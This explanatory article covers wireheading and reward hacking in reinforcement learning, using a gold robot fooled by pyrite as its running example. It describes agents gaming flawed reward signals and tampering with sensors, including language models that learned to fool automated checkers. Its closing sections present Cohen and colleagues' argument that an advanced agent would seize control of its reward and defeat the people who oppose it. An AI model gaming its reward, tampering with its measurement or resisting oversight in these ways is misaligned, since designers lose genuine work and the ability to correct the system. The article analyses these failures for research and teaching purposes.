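# Wireheading in reinforcement-learning agents: why a robot rewarded by a gold detector may not collect gold

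## The gold-collecting robot and the meaning of wireheading

In artificial intelligence, wireheading is a failure in which a machine gets its reward by acting on whatever measures or delivers that reward, instead of doing the work its designer hoped to encourage. The term is used mostly in reinforcement learning, a way of training machines in which behaviour followed by a higher numerical reward becomes more likely. The designer wants some change in the world, but the training uses a number produced by a device or program that somebody has to build. If a behaviour raises the number without bringing about that change, training still makes the behaviour more likely.

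A robot digs for gold in ground that also contains ordinary stones. It holds each object it finds against a detector on its chest. If the detector responds, an onboard program adds one unit to the robot's reward and the robot drops the object into a bin. If the detector doesn't respond, the robot throws the object aside and its reward doesn't change. Each positive signal, called a reading, is therefore worth one unit of reward. The designer wants a bin full of gold, but the detector also responds to some pieces of pyrite, an iron mineral known as fool's gold for its brassy shine. The robot gets the same reward for those pieces as for gold.

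### How reward shapes the robot

In reinforcement learning, the robot is the agent, the thing that acts. At each time step, the world is in some state, which includes the robot's position, the contents of its gripper and the ground in front of it. The robot takes an action, such as digging, walking north or lifting a stone to the detector. The world then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward of zero or one. The simplest textbook version assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but this robot can't observe whether the lump in its gripper is gold, which is part of the state, because its camera shows only a yellow lump.

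The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For a very small problem, the policy could be a table with one row per situation. In practice, it is usually a neural network that takes the robot's sensor readings as input and outputs a probability for each action.

A good policy should earn reward over a long stretch of time and not merely on the next step, so the usual measure of success is the discounted return:

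G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the next step has a weight of 1, and a reward ten steps after that has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. One lump of gold detected on the next step therefore counts for more than two lumps detected ten steps later. The formula includes only the rewards, not the gold itself.

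Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The robot starts out acting more or less at random, and occasionally an action leads to a detector reading. The learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the policy so that the actions that came before the reading become more probable in similar situations. This process repeats many thousands of times. Training changes only the policy, so the detector still responds to pyrite as it did at the start.

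### Gold, detector, reward and what the robot pursues

Saying that this robot gets its reward for finding gold conflates four things: the gold in the ground, the detector's response, the number that the program adds, and whatever the trained robot ends up pursuing. In a mine with a perfect detector and no imitation gold, the designer might never have a reason to tell them apart.

The intended goal is gold in the bin. The detector's response is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that goal. Pyrite can trigger the detector when there is no gold, and a coat of clay can hide real gold from it. Only a wire and a few lines of code connect the detector's response to the reward, so those two will agree most of the time. But a short circuit, a bug, or a robot that tampered with the wire could raise the reward with no object near the detector.

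It is harder to determine what the trained robot pursues, because no instrument measures it. The reward drives the training, but the trained robot may not pursue reward. Suppose that all the gold in the training valley lay along a stream. The robot might have learned to pursue gold, detector readings, or yellow lumps near water, and all three policies could behave the same way in that valley. They would differ only elsewhere, such as on a dry hillside or next to an exposed wire. Researchers disagree about which kind of policy tends to result from training.

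Designers can't reward the robot for gold directly, because the learning algorithm needs a signal and the presence of gold is a fact about what the lump consists of. That fact can affect training only through something that measures it, such as a detector, a chemical assay, or a geologist who looks at the lump and presses a button. The assay is also a proxy, though it is more reliable than the detector and much slower.

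Describing the goal more carefully helps only up to a point. DeepMind (2020) observes that a designer can easily leave out one of the criteria for the desired outcome, and that an agent may then satisfy the rest in a useless way. People often find it easier to judge whether a machine has succeeded than to define success in advance, which is a reason to learn the reward function, the rule that turns events into reward, from human judgements. But DeepMind also describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object and instead learned to fool its human judge by hovering between the object and the camera. The robot could similarly fool the geologist with the button by learning to show the shinier side of each lump.

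### Where the word comes from

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist with little training in physiology, came to McGill University in Montreal to study the brain. Norgren (2015) writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Peter Milner, then a graduate student, taught Olds to implant electrodes, and that the electrode in Olds's first rat ended up well forward of its midbrain target. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received a current.

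*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's account of what happened next. The experimenters found that they could steer the animal to almost any place in its box by rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock to the brain. Later they withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current at a point halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and stopped there every time, without reaching the food.

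In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner reported the lever experiments that made the discovery famous. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat spent three hours with a lever that sent a current to its brain when pressed, then thirty minutes with the current off. If the rat pressed more with the current on than off, the experimenters concluded that the current acted as a reward at that place in the brain. For electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, they described the reward's control over the animal as "extreme".

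*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats that got no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay where they stood to look out of the box, and about five times an hour or less afterwards. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and to as many as 7,000 with the electrode in one part of the midbrain. The effect depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. Of 76 electrodes in one early trial, 36 made the rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and 29 had no effect on motivation.

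Olds also considered whether the small box merely made the rats press compulsively, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. On the first run of each day, before they had felt any current that day, the rats averaged over 100 seconds on the first day and about 12 seconds on the fourth. Compulsive pressing does not explain this improvement. The rats had learned where the current was and went there. To reach it, they also endured more painful shocks to their feet than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

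Many retellings add that the rats pressed until they died. Yampolskiy writes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that self-stimulation drove out all interest in food, water and sleep and led to premature death. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, some of the rats died of hunger or thirst. The figures that Olds published in 1958 are less extreme. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes nearer the front of the brain slowed down considerably once they had the lever all day. Some rats did starve themselves in a 1965 experiment that offered food and stimulation during the same limited sessions. Of ten rats with electrodes aimed at the hypothalamus, six almost completely ignored the food and four kept their weight.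 The retellings therefore have some basis, but not every rat starved itself, and the outcome depended on where the electrode was and how the experimenters arranged the meals.

The science-fiction writer Larry Niven later coined the word "wirehead" in his novella "Death by Ecstasy" (1969) for a person with an implant that feeds current to the pleasure centre of the brain. Niven's wireheads usually die of self-neglect, which may have helped spread the darker version of the rat story.

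Writers on artificial intelligence then borrowed the word by analogy. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the rat, which pushed a bar to send current through a wire to its reward centre, with a reinforcement-learning agent, which may be able to act to increase the reward it observes. He had in mind the "delusion box", an imaginary device introduced by Ring and Orseau in 2011 that lets an agent alter its own inputs at will. Hibbard considers the parallel precise for reinforcement-learning agents because they have a reward signal, while machines without one have no exact counterpart to the rat's electrode.

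The experimenters installed the rat's shortcut and put the lever where the rat would easily find it, but a robot in a mine would have to come across its shortcut by accident or work out that one exists.

Real cases of wireheading were scarce for a long time. Yampolskiy could offer only two historical examples, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so it achieved a very high rating without contributing anything. Researchers now produce such behaviour on purpose. For example, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies the term "wireheading" to reinforcement-learning agents that can take an explicit tamper action.

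### Reward hacking, wireheading and tampering

Reward hacking is gaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend, whether or not the agent interferes with the measurement. The robot that fills its bin with pyrite is reward hacking. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) introduce the idea with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn into gold and loses his food and his daughter as a result. Unlike Midas, who wished for the wrong thing, the robot's designer wanted something sensible but rewarded something else.

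Wireheading is gaining reward by acting on the process that measures or delivers it. For example, the robot could run a current into the wire behind the detector, raising the count without collecting any gold. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem as an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor.

Reward tampering means changing the reward function, the feedback that shapes it, or its inputs. The robot tampers with its reward if it rewrites the program so that each reading adds a hundred to the reward, or if it keeps the geologist away from the button while a faulty program continues to reward it.

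Input tampering is the kind of reward tampering in which an agent feeds false evidence to a working reward function. The robot might leave a single nugget wedged against the detector's window. The nugget is real gold, and the detector and the counting program both work correctly, but the bin stays empty. With γ = 0.9, a robot that digs up one piece of gold every five steps has a return of about 1.6. A robot that gets a reading from the wedged nugget on every step, forever, has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the maximum possible with one unit of reward per step.

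These terms overlap. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "classical wireheading" for a cleaning robot that destroys the camera that sees the rubbish, changes its reward function, or interferes with the feed from the reward function to the learning algorithm. Reward tampering includes many of the same behaviours. Authors also disagree on whether collecting pyrite counts as wireheading. The Next Web (2021) applies the word to a robot that is rewarded for using cleaning fluid and pours it down the sink, while *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) keeps it for agents that manipulate the measurement itself.

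## How false alarms become the robot's target

Ordinary false positives, where the detector responds to something other than gold, can lead the robot to fill its bin with pyrite, even if it never tampers with its wiring and every part works as intended. How much harm they do depends on the detector and on what is in the ground.

Suppose the detector responds to 98% of gold nuggets and 30% of pyrite pieces. (All the robot's figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) Before sending the robot out, the designer tests the detector on a tray of 90 nuggets and 10 pieces of pyrite. On average, the nuggets produce 88.2 readings and the pyrite produces 3, so 96.7% of the readings come from gold. The designer could reasonably conclude that a reading nearly always means gold.

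In the field, the robot can work either a gold seam, where it digs up 3 nuggets an hour, or a bed of loose pyrite, where it gathers 30 pieces an hour. The seam yields 3 × 0.98 = 2.94 gold readings an hour, and the pyrite bed yields 30 × 0.30 = 9. The detector's error rates are the same as they were on the tray, but the 96.7% figure depended on nine-tenths of the tray being gold. At the pyrite bed, none of the gold readings come from gold.

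How good would the detector have to be? If f is the false-positive rate, the pyrite bed pays 30f readings an hour, which equals the pay from gold when f = 2.94/30, or about 9.8%. Above that rate, pyrite pays better. More generally, if the robot can gather g nuggets or p pieces of pyrite an hour, and the detector responds to a fraction t of the nuggets, pyrite pays better whenever

p × f > g × t

Pyrite is ten times as quick to gather as gold, so gathering gold yields more reward only if the detector responds to gold more than ten times as readily as to pyrite. It responds only about three times as readily, so the robot gets more reward by gathering pyrite.

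### How the update moves the robot

A very simple learning rule is enough to take the robot from the seam to the pyrite bed. For each place, the robot keeps an estimate Q of how many readings an hour there will bring. After each hour it corrects the estimate for the place where it has just worked:

Q becomes Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the number of readings in that hour and a is a step size between 0 and 1. With a = 0.2, the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the latest result.

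Say the robot has so far worked only at the seam, so its estimate is 2.94 for the seam and 0 for the pyrite bed. It goes wherever the estimate is higher, except that in one hour out of twenty it tries the other place. Learning algorithms need some exploration of this kind, since a robot that never left the seam could never find anything better. If every hour at the pyrite bed brings the average of 9 readings, the estimate for the bed develops like this:

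| Hour at the pyrite bed | Q before | r − Q | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 9 | 1.80 |
| 2nd | 1.80 | 7.20 | 3.24 |
| 3rd | 3.24 | 5.76 | 4.39 |
| 10th | 7.79 | 1.21 | 8.03 |

After the second visit, the robot's estimate for the pyrite bed is higher than its estimate for the seam, and from then on it spends nineteen hours out of twenty on pyrite. With one trial every twenty hours, the change takes about forty hours of work. Random variation in the number of readings would hardly affect this, because an hour at the seam can't produce more than three readings, and about 99% of hours at the pyrite bed produce at least four.

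The rule contains no term for gold, so a reading from pyrite enters the subtraction like any other. Such a reading is a corrupt reward, meaning that it differs from the reward the designer would have given with full knowledge. The robot doesn't have to know that the designer wants gold or that pyrite is an imitation, and it doesn't intend to deceive anybody. The rule determines where the robot digs, but not whether it has a goal or what that goal might be.

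Many current systems adjust the policy directly instead of keeping estimates like these. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what false positives do in one such case, a language model whose answers an automatic checker marks right or wrong. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If b is the share of bad attempts, it changes over time as

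db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²

where η is the speed of learning, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Apart from J, every quantity on the right is positive while b lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If the checker accepts good answers more often than bad ones, the bad ones die out, and its errors only slow this down. If it accepts bad answers more often, they take over. In experiments on Python programming tasks, Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the checker and found the same switch at J = 0.

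The robot goes to the pyrite bed even though the gold detector's J, 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68, looks comfortably safe. This happens because a bad answer takes up one attempt, just as a good one does, whereas the robot can process ten pieces of pyrite in the time it needs for one nugget. If pyrite were as slow to dig up as gold, it would produce only 0.9 positive readings an hour, and the two conditions would agree. Scoring the detector one lump at a time does not measure this difference in speed.

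### A better average can leave the problem in place

Suppose the designer improves the detector until it responds to only 5% of pyrite pieces, with no change for gold. On the tray, 99.4% of readings now come from gold. A robot that collects pyrite without selecting pieces gets 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 readings an hour, about half as many as it would get from the seam. The false-positive rate is well below the break-even rate of 9.8%, so the designer seems to have solved the problem.

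But the 5% is an average, and the errors may not be spread evenly. Suppose that 6.25% of the pyrite pieces have a coppery tint and set off the detector 80% of the time, while the rest never do. The average is still 0.0625 × 0.80 = 5%. If the robot can detect the tint with its camera, it can keep separate estimates for tinted and plain pieces. The same update will move the first estimate towards 0.8 readings a piece and leave the second at zero. Once the robot can gather 10 tinted pieces an hour, it can get 8 readings an hour from pyrite. The designer has cut the false-positive rate to a sixth of what it was, but the most readings the robot can get from pyrite has fallen only from 9 an hour to 8.

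The robot would need to find only about 3.7 tinted pieces an hour to match its reward from gold, but even ten an hour might be feasible. A random thirty pieces contain fewer than two tinted ones, so if these were spread evenly through the bed, the robot would have to look over 160 pieces an hour to find ten. Looking is quicker than digging, and the search would be easier still if the tinted pieces lay together in one patch.

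The designer would probably not have had much warning from the tray, because ten pieces of pyrite drawn at random have a 52% chance of including no tinted ones.

The detector's average error on the designer's sample weights its error on each kind of object by that kind's share of the sample. A robot that chooses what to pick up changes those shares. If it can multiply the share of any one kind by at most k, the error on the objects it selects is at most k times the original average. Here the robot raises the share of tinted pieces from 6.25% to 100%, so k is 16 and the error rises from 5% to 80%. The average error rate therefore sets no useful limit on the error among selected objects unless the designer also knows how selective the robot can become.

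If the 5% came instead from electrical noise unrelated to the piece, every piece would be equally likely to set off the detector, and the robot would gain nothing by learning to sort them. This assumes that the robot tests each piece once. If it could test the same piece sixty times an hour, it would get an average of 3 positive readings an hour even at 5%, slightly more than it would get from the seam.

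### Errors that training can find

Experiments on language models support the distinction between random errors and errors that an agent can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in the checker that marked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. In other runs, the checker wrongly accepted every answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of correct reasoning, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as its output.

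Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the model got 85.6% of the problems right at the first attempt without planted errors. That figure was 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and fell to 0.6% with the "python" error.

The initial error rate poorly predicted these results. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker's false-positive rate started very low. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about the fiftieth training step. The answers had changed while the checker's rule stayed the same, just as the robot's choice of pyrite changes while its detector stays the same.

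An agent can learn to exploit false alarms that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a second language model judged the answers against a reference solution. The model in training ended up producing only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

Some false positives stay harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that were too weak to catch every wrong program. Training did not increase the share of wrong programs that passed in any of the three families it compared, and in one the share fell slightly. The study attributes this to the tests still separating right from wrong on average, so that J was well above zero. It also warns that averages are too coarse for checking a reward, because the errors are not spread evenly. Gupta and Joshi describe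 a planted trigger that worked only half the time, and training did not lead to its exploitation, probably because correct answers earned more reward. The gold robot can get its reward from a 30% error only because pyrite is so plentiful.

Chance matters too, since training can't reinforce what the agent never does. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, the same setup was run from ten different random starts, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. They conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. The tinted pyrite fits that conclusion well, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

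### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed a similar problem before machine-learning researchers did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a pattern in past statistics is likely to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. It is now best known as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

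The saying covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, of which two matter most for a robot that leaves its detector alone. (The other two involve intervening in the causes that link the measure to the goal, and other agents with goals of their own.)

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Suppose the detector gave a graded score, and true gold content and measurement error were independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance. A lump with a score of 4 would then have an expected gold content of only 2, because on average half of its score would be error. It would still be a better choice than a lump with a score of 3. The tray shows the same mild effect with yes-or-no readings. Keeping only the lumps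 that produced a reading raises the share of gold from 90% to 96.7%, so selection by the detector helps, although some pyrite gets through. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart to deal with, since a designer who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into conditions where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is too strong for the instrument. Suppose the designer measured a false-positive rate of 30% on dry pyrite, but wet pyrite sets off the detector 60% of the time. A robot that learns from readings will drift towards wet ground, where pyrite gives 18 readings an hour and the designer's figure is wrong. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two kinds to that between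 interpolation and extrapolation.

The tinted pyrite is mostly a case of errors found by selection. Those pieces were already in the ground, and a designer could have spotted them by testing a few hundred pieces and examining each failure. But a larger sample of dry pyrite would never have revealed the problem with wet pyrite. The robot's original move from the seam to the pyrite bed partly fits both cases. The detector made the same errors there as on the tray, but the rule that a reading means gold depended on the tray's mixture, and the bed had a different one.

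In its simplest form, regressional noise only makes the gains smaller than they look, but the robot's gold output falls from 3 nuggets an hour to none. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that which version holds depends on how likely very large discrepancies between measure and goal are, with long tails favouring the strong version.

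*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a rare error can do this. A system produces one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. At these probabilities, the correlation between reward and quality works out at about 0.88, but the rare third output has the highest reward and the lowest quality. A system that optimises the reward hard enough will produce only that output, and average quality will fall from about 0.74 to 0.4.

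### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure that none of this will happen. They compare two reward functions, which can be thought of as the true one and the proxy, by how they rank policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the first and J₂(π) for its expected return under the second. (This J has nothing to do with the checker's J above.) The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies and a given environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

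J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the two functions rank in opposite orders. A tie under one function doesn't count. With the original detector, digging at the seam yields 3 nuggets and 2.94 readings, while digging at the pyrite bed yields 0 nuggets and 9 readings, so readings are a hackable proxy for gold. Two functions that rank all policies identically are equivalent, and a function that gives every policy the same return is trivial.

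Their main result concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities. On that set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. So a proxy that departs from the designer's ranking at all, even by breaking a tie, can also reverse the designer's order for some pair of policies.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count for an action in a given state is the expected number of times it takes that action there, with later times discounted. The expected return is the sum of each count multiplied by its reward. If two such linear functions don't rise in exactly the same direction, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other. The set of all stochastic policies leaves room for a small step in that direction.

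The gold robot shows how small that step can be. Suppose an excellent detector responds to pyrite only 0.1% of the time, with the same chance for every piece, so that the pyrite bed yields 0.03 readings an hour. A policy that spends half its hours at the seam and half idle yields 1.5 nuggets and 1.47 readings an hour. Another that spends 49.6% of its hours at the seam, 50% at the pyrite bed and 0.4% idle yields 1.488 nuggets and about 1.473 readings. The second policy gets more readings but finds less gold, so the proxy is hackable. But the loss of gold is under 1%, and spending every hour at the seam still yields the most readings.

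If the detector never responded to pyrite and missed 2% of nuggets at random, readings would always be 0.98 times the gold, and the two rankings would be identical. By this definition, missed gold does no harm as long as the misses don't depend on what the robot does.

Restricting the robot to policies that already score well on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the result. A finite list of policies can help, however. Suppose the robot has only three fixed routines: dig at the seam, gather whatever pyrite it finds, or stand idle. With the 5% detector, these produce 2.94, 1.5 and 0 readings an hour and yield 3, 0 and 0 nuggets. The readings rank gathering pyrite above standing idle, although neither yields gold, but they never rank a routine above one that yields more gold. The proxy is therefore unhackable on this list. Adding a fourth routine that seeks out tinted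 pyrite, with 8 readings an hour and no gold, makes it hackable again.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial, non-equivalent unhackable proxy exists for every finite set of policies with at least two different sets of visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem also requires that the visit counts don't all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, any non-trivial reward function ranks one above the other, so two such functions give either the same ranking or opposite rankings. This minor correction doesn't change the main result.

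Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one and doesn't account for how likely training is to come across either. It is also symmetric, so a policy that finds plenty of gold with few readings counts as much as one that gets plenty of readings with no gold, although the second is far more worrying. They prove the results only for finite environments, with rewards that depend on the current step and not on the whole history. An unhackable proxy guarantees that no hacking will occur, but they note that a hackable one is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive to define a reasonable proxy.

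The theorem shows that leaving out only details does not guarantee that a simplified reward will be safe under every policy. To judge a particular detector, though, a designer needs to know the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

### When the detector is good enough

The seam yields the gold robot 2.94 readings an hour, so gold remains the better choice as long as every kind of imitation the robot can learn to seek out yields fewer. A few pieces of pyrite may still end up in the bin, but the robot has no reason to look for them.

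If pyrite is scarce, even the original detector is good enough. At a false-positive rate of 30%, the robot would need to find 9.8 pieces of pyrite an hour to get as many positive readings as it gets from the seam. If the ground yields only five, pyrite produces 1.5 positive readings an hour.

Imitations can also take too much effort to be worth pursuing. The designer could make them less rewarding by deducting a fixed amount for every lump the robot tests. With a deduction of 0.23, the seam yields 2.94 − 0.69 = 2.25 an hour and the original pyrite bed yields 9 − 6.9 = 2.1, so gold is slightly better. The same deduction fails against the tinted pieces, because ten of them an hour still yield 8 − 2.3 = 5.7. The deduction would have to be above about 0.72 to make gold the better choice there, and the seam would then yield less than 0.8 an hour.

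Otherwise the detector has to reject imitations reliably, perhaps with a second sensor or an occasional assay. The break-even rate of 9.8% then applies to each kind of pyrite that the robot can gather at 30 pieces an hour, not to the average over all pyrite. For a kind it can gather at 10 an hour, the break-even rate is 29.4%, and the rate for the tinted pieces is far higher.

A detector that passes this test may fail it later if the seam thins out. If the seam yields only one nugget an hour, hourly readings from gold drop to 0.98, and the break-even false-alarm rate for ordinary pyrite falls to about 3.3%. With the improved detector, whose false-alarm rate averages 5%, the robot would then go to the pyrite bed even if it had never learned to notice the tint.

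## Why readings alone cannot tell gold from its imitation

The learning rule that moved the robot to the pyrite bed kept one number for each place and contained nothing about where reward comes from. A smarter robot could record every lump it checks, form explanations of why only some lumps bring reward, and test those explanations against the record. It might then work out from experience that the designer meant gold.

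### Two explanations of the same record

Call the idea that reward arrives when the lump is gold the gold hypothesis. The reading hypothesis is that reward arrives when the detector responds, whatever the lump is made of. A robot that reasons with probabilities starts with some odds between the two and revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | gold hypothesis) / P(data | reading hypothesis)

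The fraction compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. If the data are equally probable under both, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change.

Suppose the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of gold. It trains in a valley without pyrite, where every nugget produces a detector reading and a reward, and ordinary stones produce neither. Both hypotheses predict all of this, so every lump multiplies the odds by 1. After a million lumps the robot predicts its reward perfectly, but the odds are still 9 to 1. A faster computer or a longer training run would make no difference.

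To separate the hypotheses, the robot needs a case where the detector is wrong about whether gold is present, and another way to tell that it is wrong. Suppose the robot can measure density. Gold is nearly four times as dense as pyrite, so the robot can recognise a lump that is much too light to be gold. It holds such a lump to the detector, the detector responds, and the reward arrives. This reward was certain under the reading hypothesis but improbable under the gold hypothesis, say 1% to allow for a glitch. The odds fall from 9 to 1 in favour of the gold hypothesis to about 11 to 1 against, and a second light lump with the same result takes them to about 1,100 to 1 against. A gold nugget caked in clay, which brings no reading and no reward, also counts against the gold hypothesis.

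The robot can therefore separate the hypotheses by fooling the detector, and the result supports the reading hypothesis. The robot is right to draw this conclusion, because the designer connected the reward to the detector. A better reasoner will reach it sooner. In ground that contains pyrite, the robot doesn't have to plan the test, because ordinary digging will turn up light lumps that set off the detector.

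The robot's rewards could mean that the designer wants gold and has fitted a detector that sometimes errs, or that the designer wants the readings themselves. Both explanations predict a reward for the light lump and none for the nugget in clay. They agree about every reading the robot could take, including the ones it gets by fooling the detector, so no reading can change the odds between them. A person in the robot's place could easily choose between them, knowing that gold is valuable and that hardly anybody wants a detector to go off for its own sake, but the robot can't get that knowledge from its readings.

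### An agent that investigates its own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) builds a general argument on this ambiguity. Suppose people give an agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that". It then has an incentive to intervene in the process that provides its reward.

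Cohen explains the reasoning with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a program turns the image into a reward for the agent. Two models of the world explain all the agent's past rewards equally well. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number in the camera's image. The agent can test which model is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which rules out the distal model.

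For the gold robot, the distal model is the gold hypothesis and the proximal model is the reading hypothesis. But the box is much more accurate than the gold detector, since Cohen stipulates that its number is always right. So even if the detector never responded to pyrite, the designer would have the same problem as long as the robot could find some way to interfere between the lump and the reward.

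The argument relies on six assumptions about an advanced agent, each of which supports a different step:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. This brings the proximal model into consideration. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each, and can do well only if it uses the first few rounds to find out what earns reward.
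2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information. This gives it a reason to test the two models.
3. The agent doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. Without this assumption, it could dismiss the proximal model and never test it.
4. The test is cheap. This means that the agent goes ahead with it, and the result favours the proximal model.
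5. Some course of action would give the agent secure control over its reward. This turns an incentive to intervene into an opportunity.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. This covers the case where people try to stop it.

With the last two assumptions, the argument concludes that an agent that prefers to control its reward would also come into conflict with people. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

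Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how likely the robot thinks each hypothesis is, how many readings it loses by testing and how long it expects to go on working. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of the gold hypothesis, and a test takes an hour that it would have spent at the seam, so it loses 2.94 readings. If the reading hypothesis is true, the robot can move to the original pyrite bed and get 9 readings an hour, a gain of 6.06. Over N further hours, the expected gain from the test is 0.01 × 6.06 × N readings, which exceeds the 2.94 lost once N is above about 49. A robot with a hundred hours of digging left should run the test, even though it expects the gold hypothesis to be right. If it gave the reading hypothesis only one chance in a million, it would need about 485,000 hours of digging, or 55 years without a break, to make the test worthwhile.

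### Objections to the argument

Cohen accepts that some of the assumptions can fail. A chess program may never consider the proximal model, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a model with a planet, a computer on it and a simulated game inside the computer. He expects this protection to be weaker in agents that already need to understand cameras and computers for their work, since the proximal model adds little complexity for them. He has also designed an agent that doesn't plan the way the second assumption requires, though he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce one. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead would have little reason to give up reward to run a test.

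One of the podcast's hosts suggested that trainers show the agent counterexamples by putting paper in front of the camera a few times and marking the resulting rewards as invalid. For the gold robot, the designer would hold pyrite to the detector and press a button that cancels the reward. Cohen replied that the proximal model needs only a small amendment to fit the new data: reward follows the reading unless somebody has pressed the button. The amended model is slightly more complicated, and he left open whether enough counterexamples could make an agent disregard it from the start. If they did, they would work by changing the odds the agent starts with, because the amended model still fits all the data.

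One of the hosts also objected that an agent capable of taking over the world could presumably alter its own code instead, which looks much easier. Cohen answered that an agent that only did that would expect people to switch it off the next day. To secure its reward for a million years, it would have to remove every threat it could, and it would keep going even if the remaining risk was already one in a million. The host was not fully persuaded. Cohen's answer depends heavily on the agent giving weight to the distant future. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier for the gold robot, a reward a hundred steps away has a weight of about 0.00003, so the agent gains almost nothing by protecting it.

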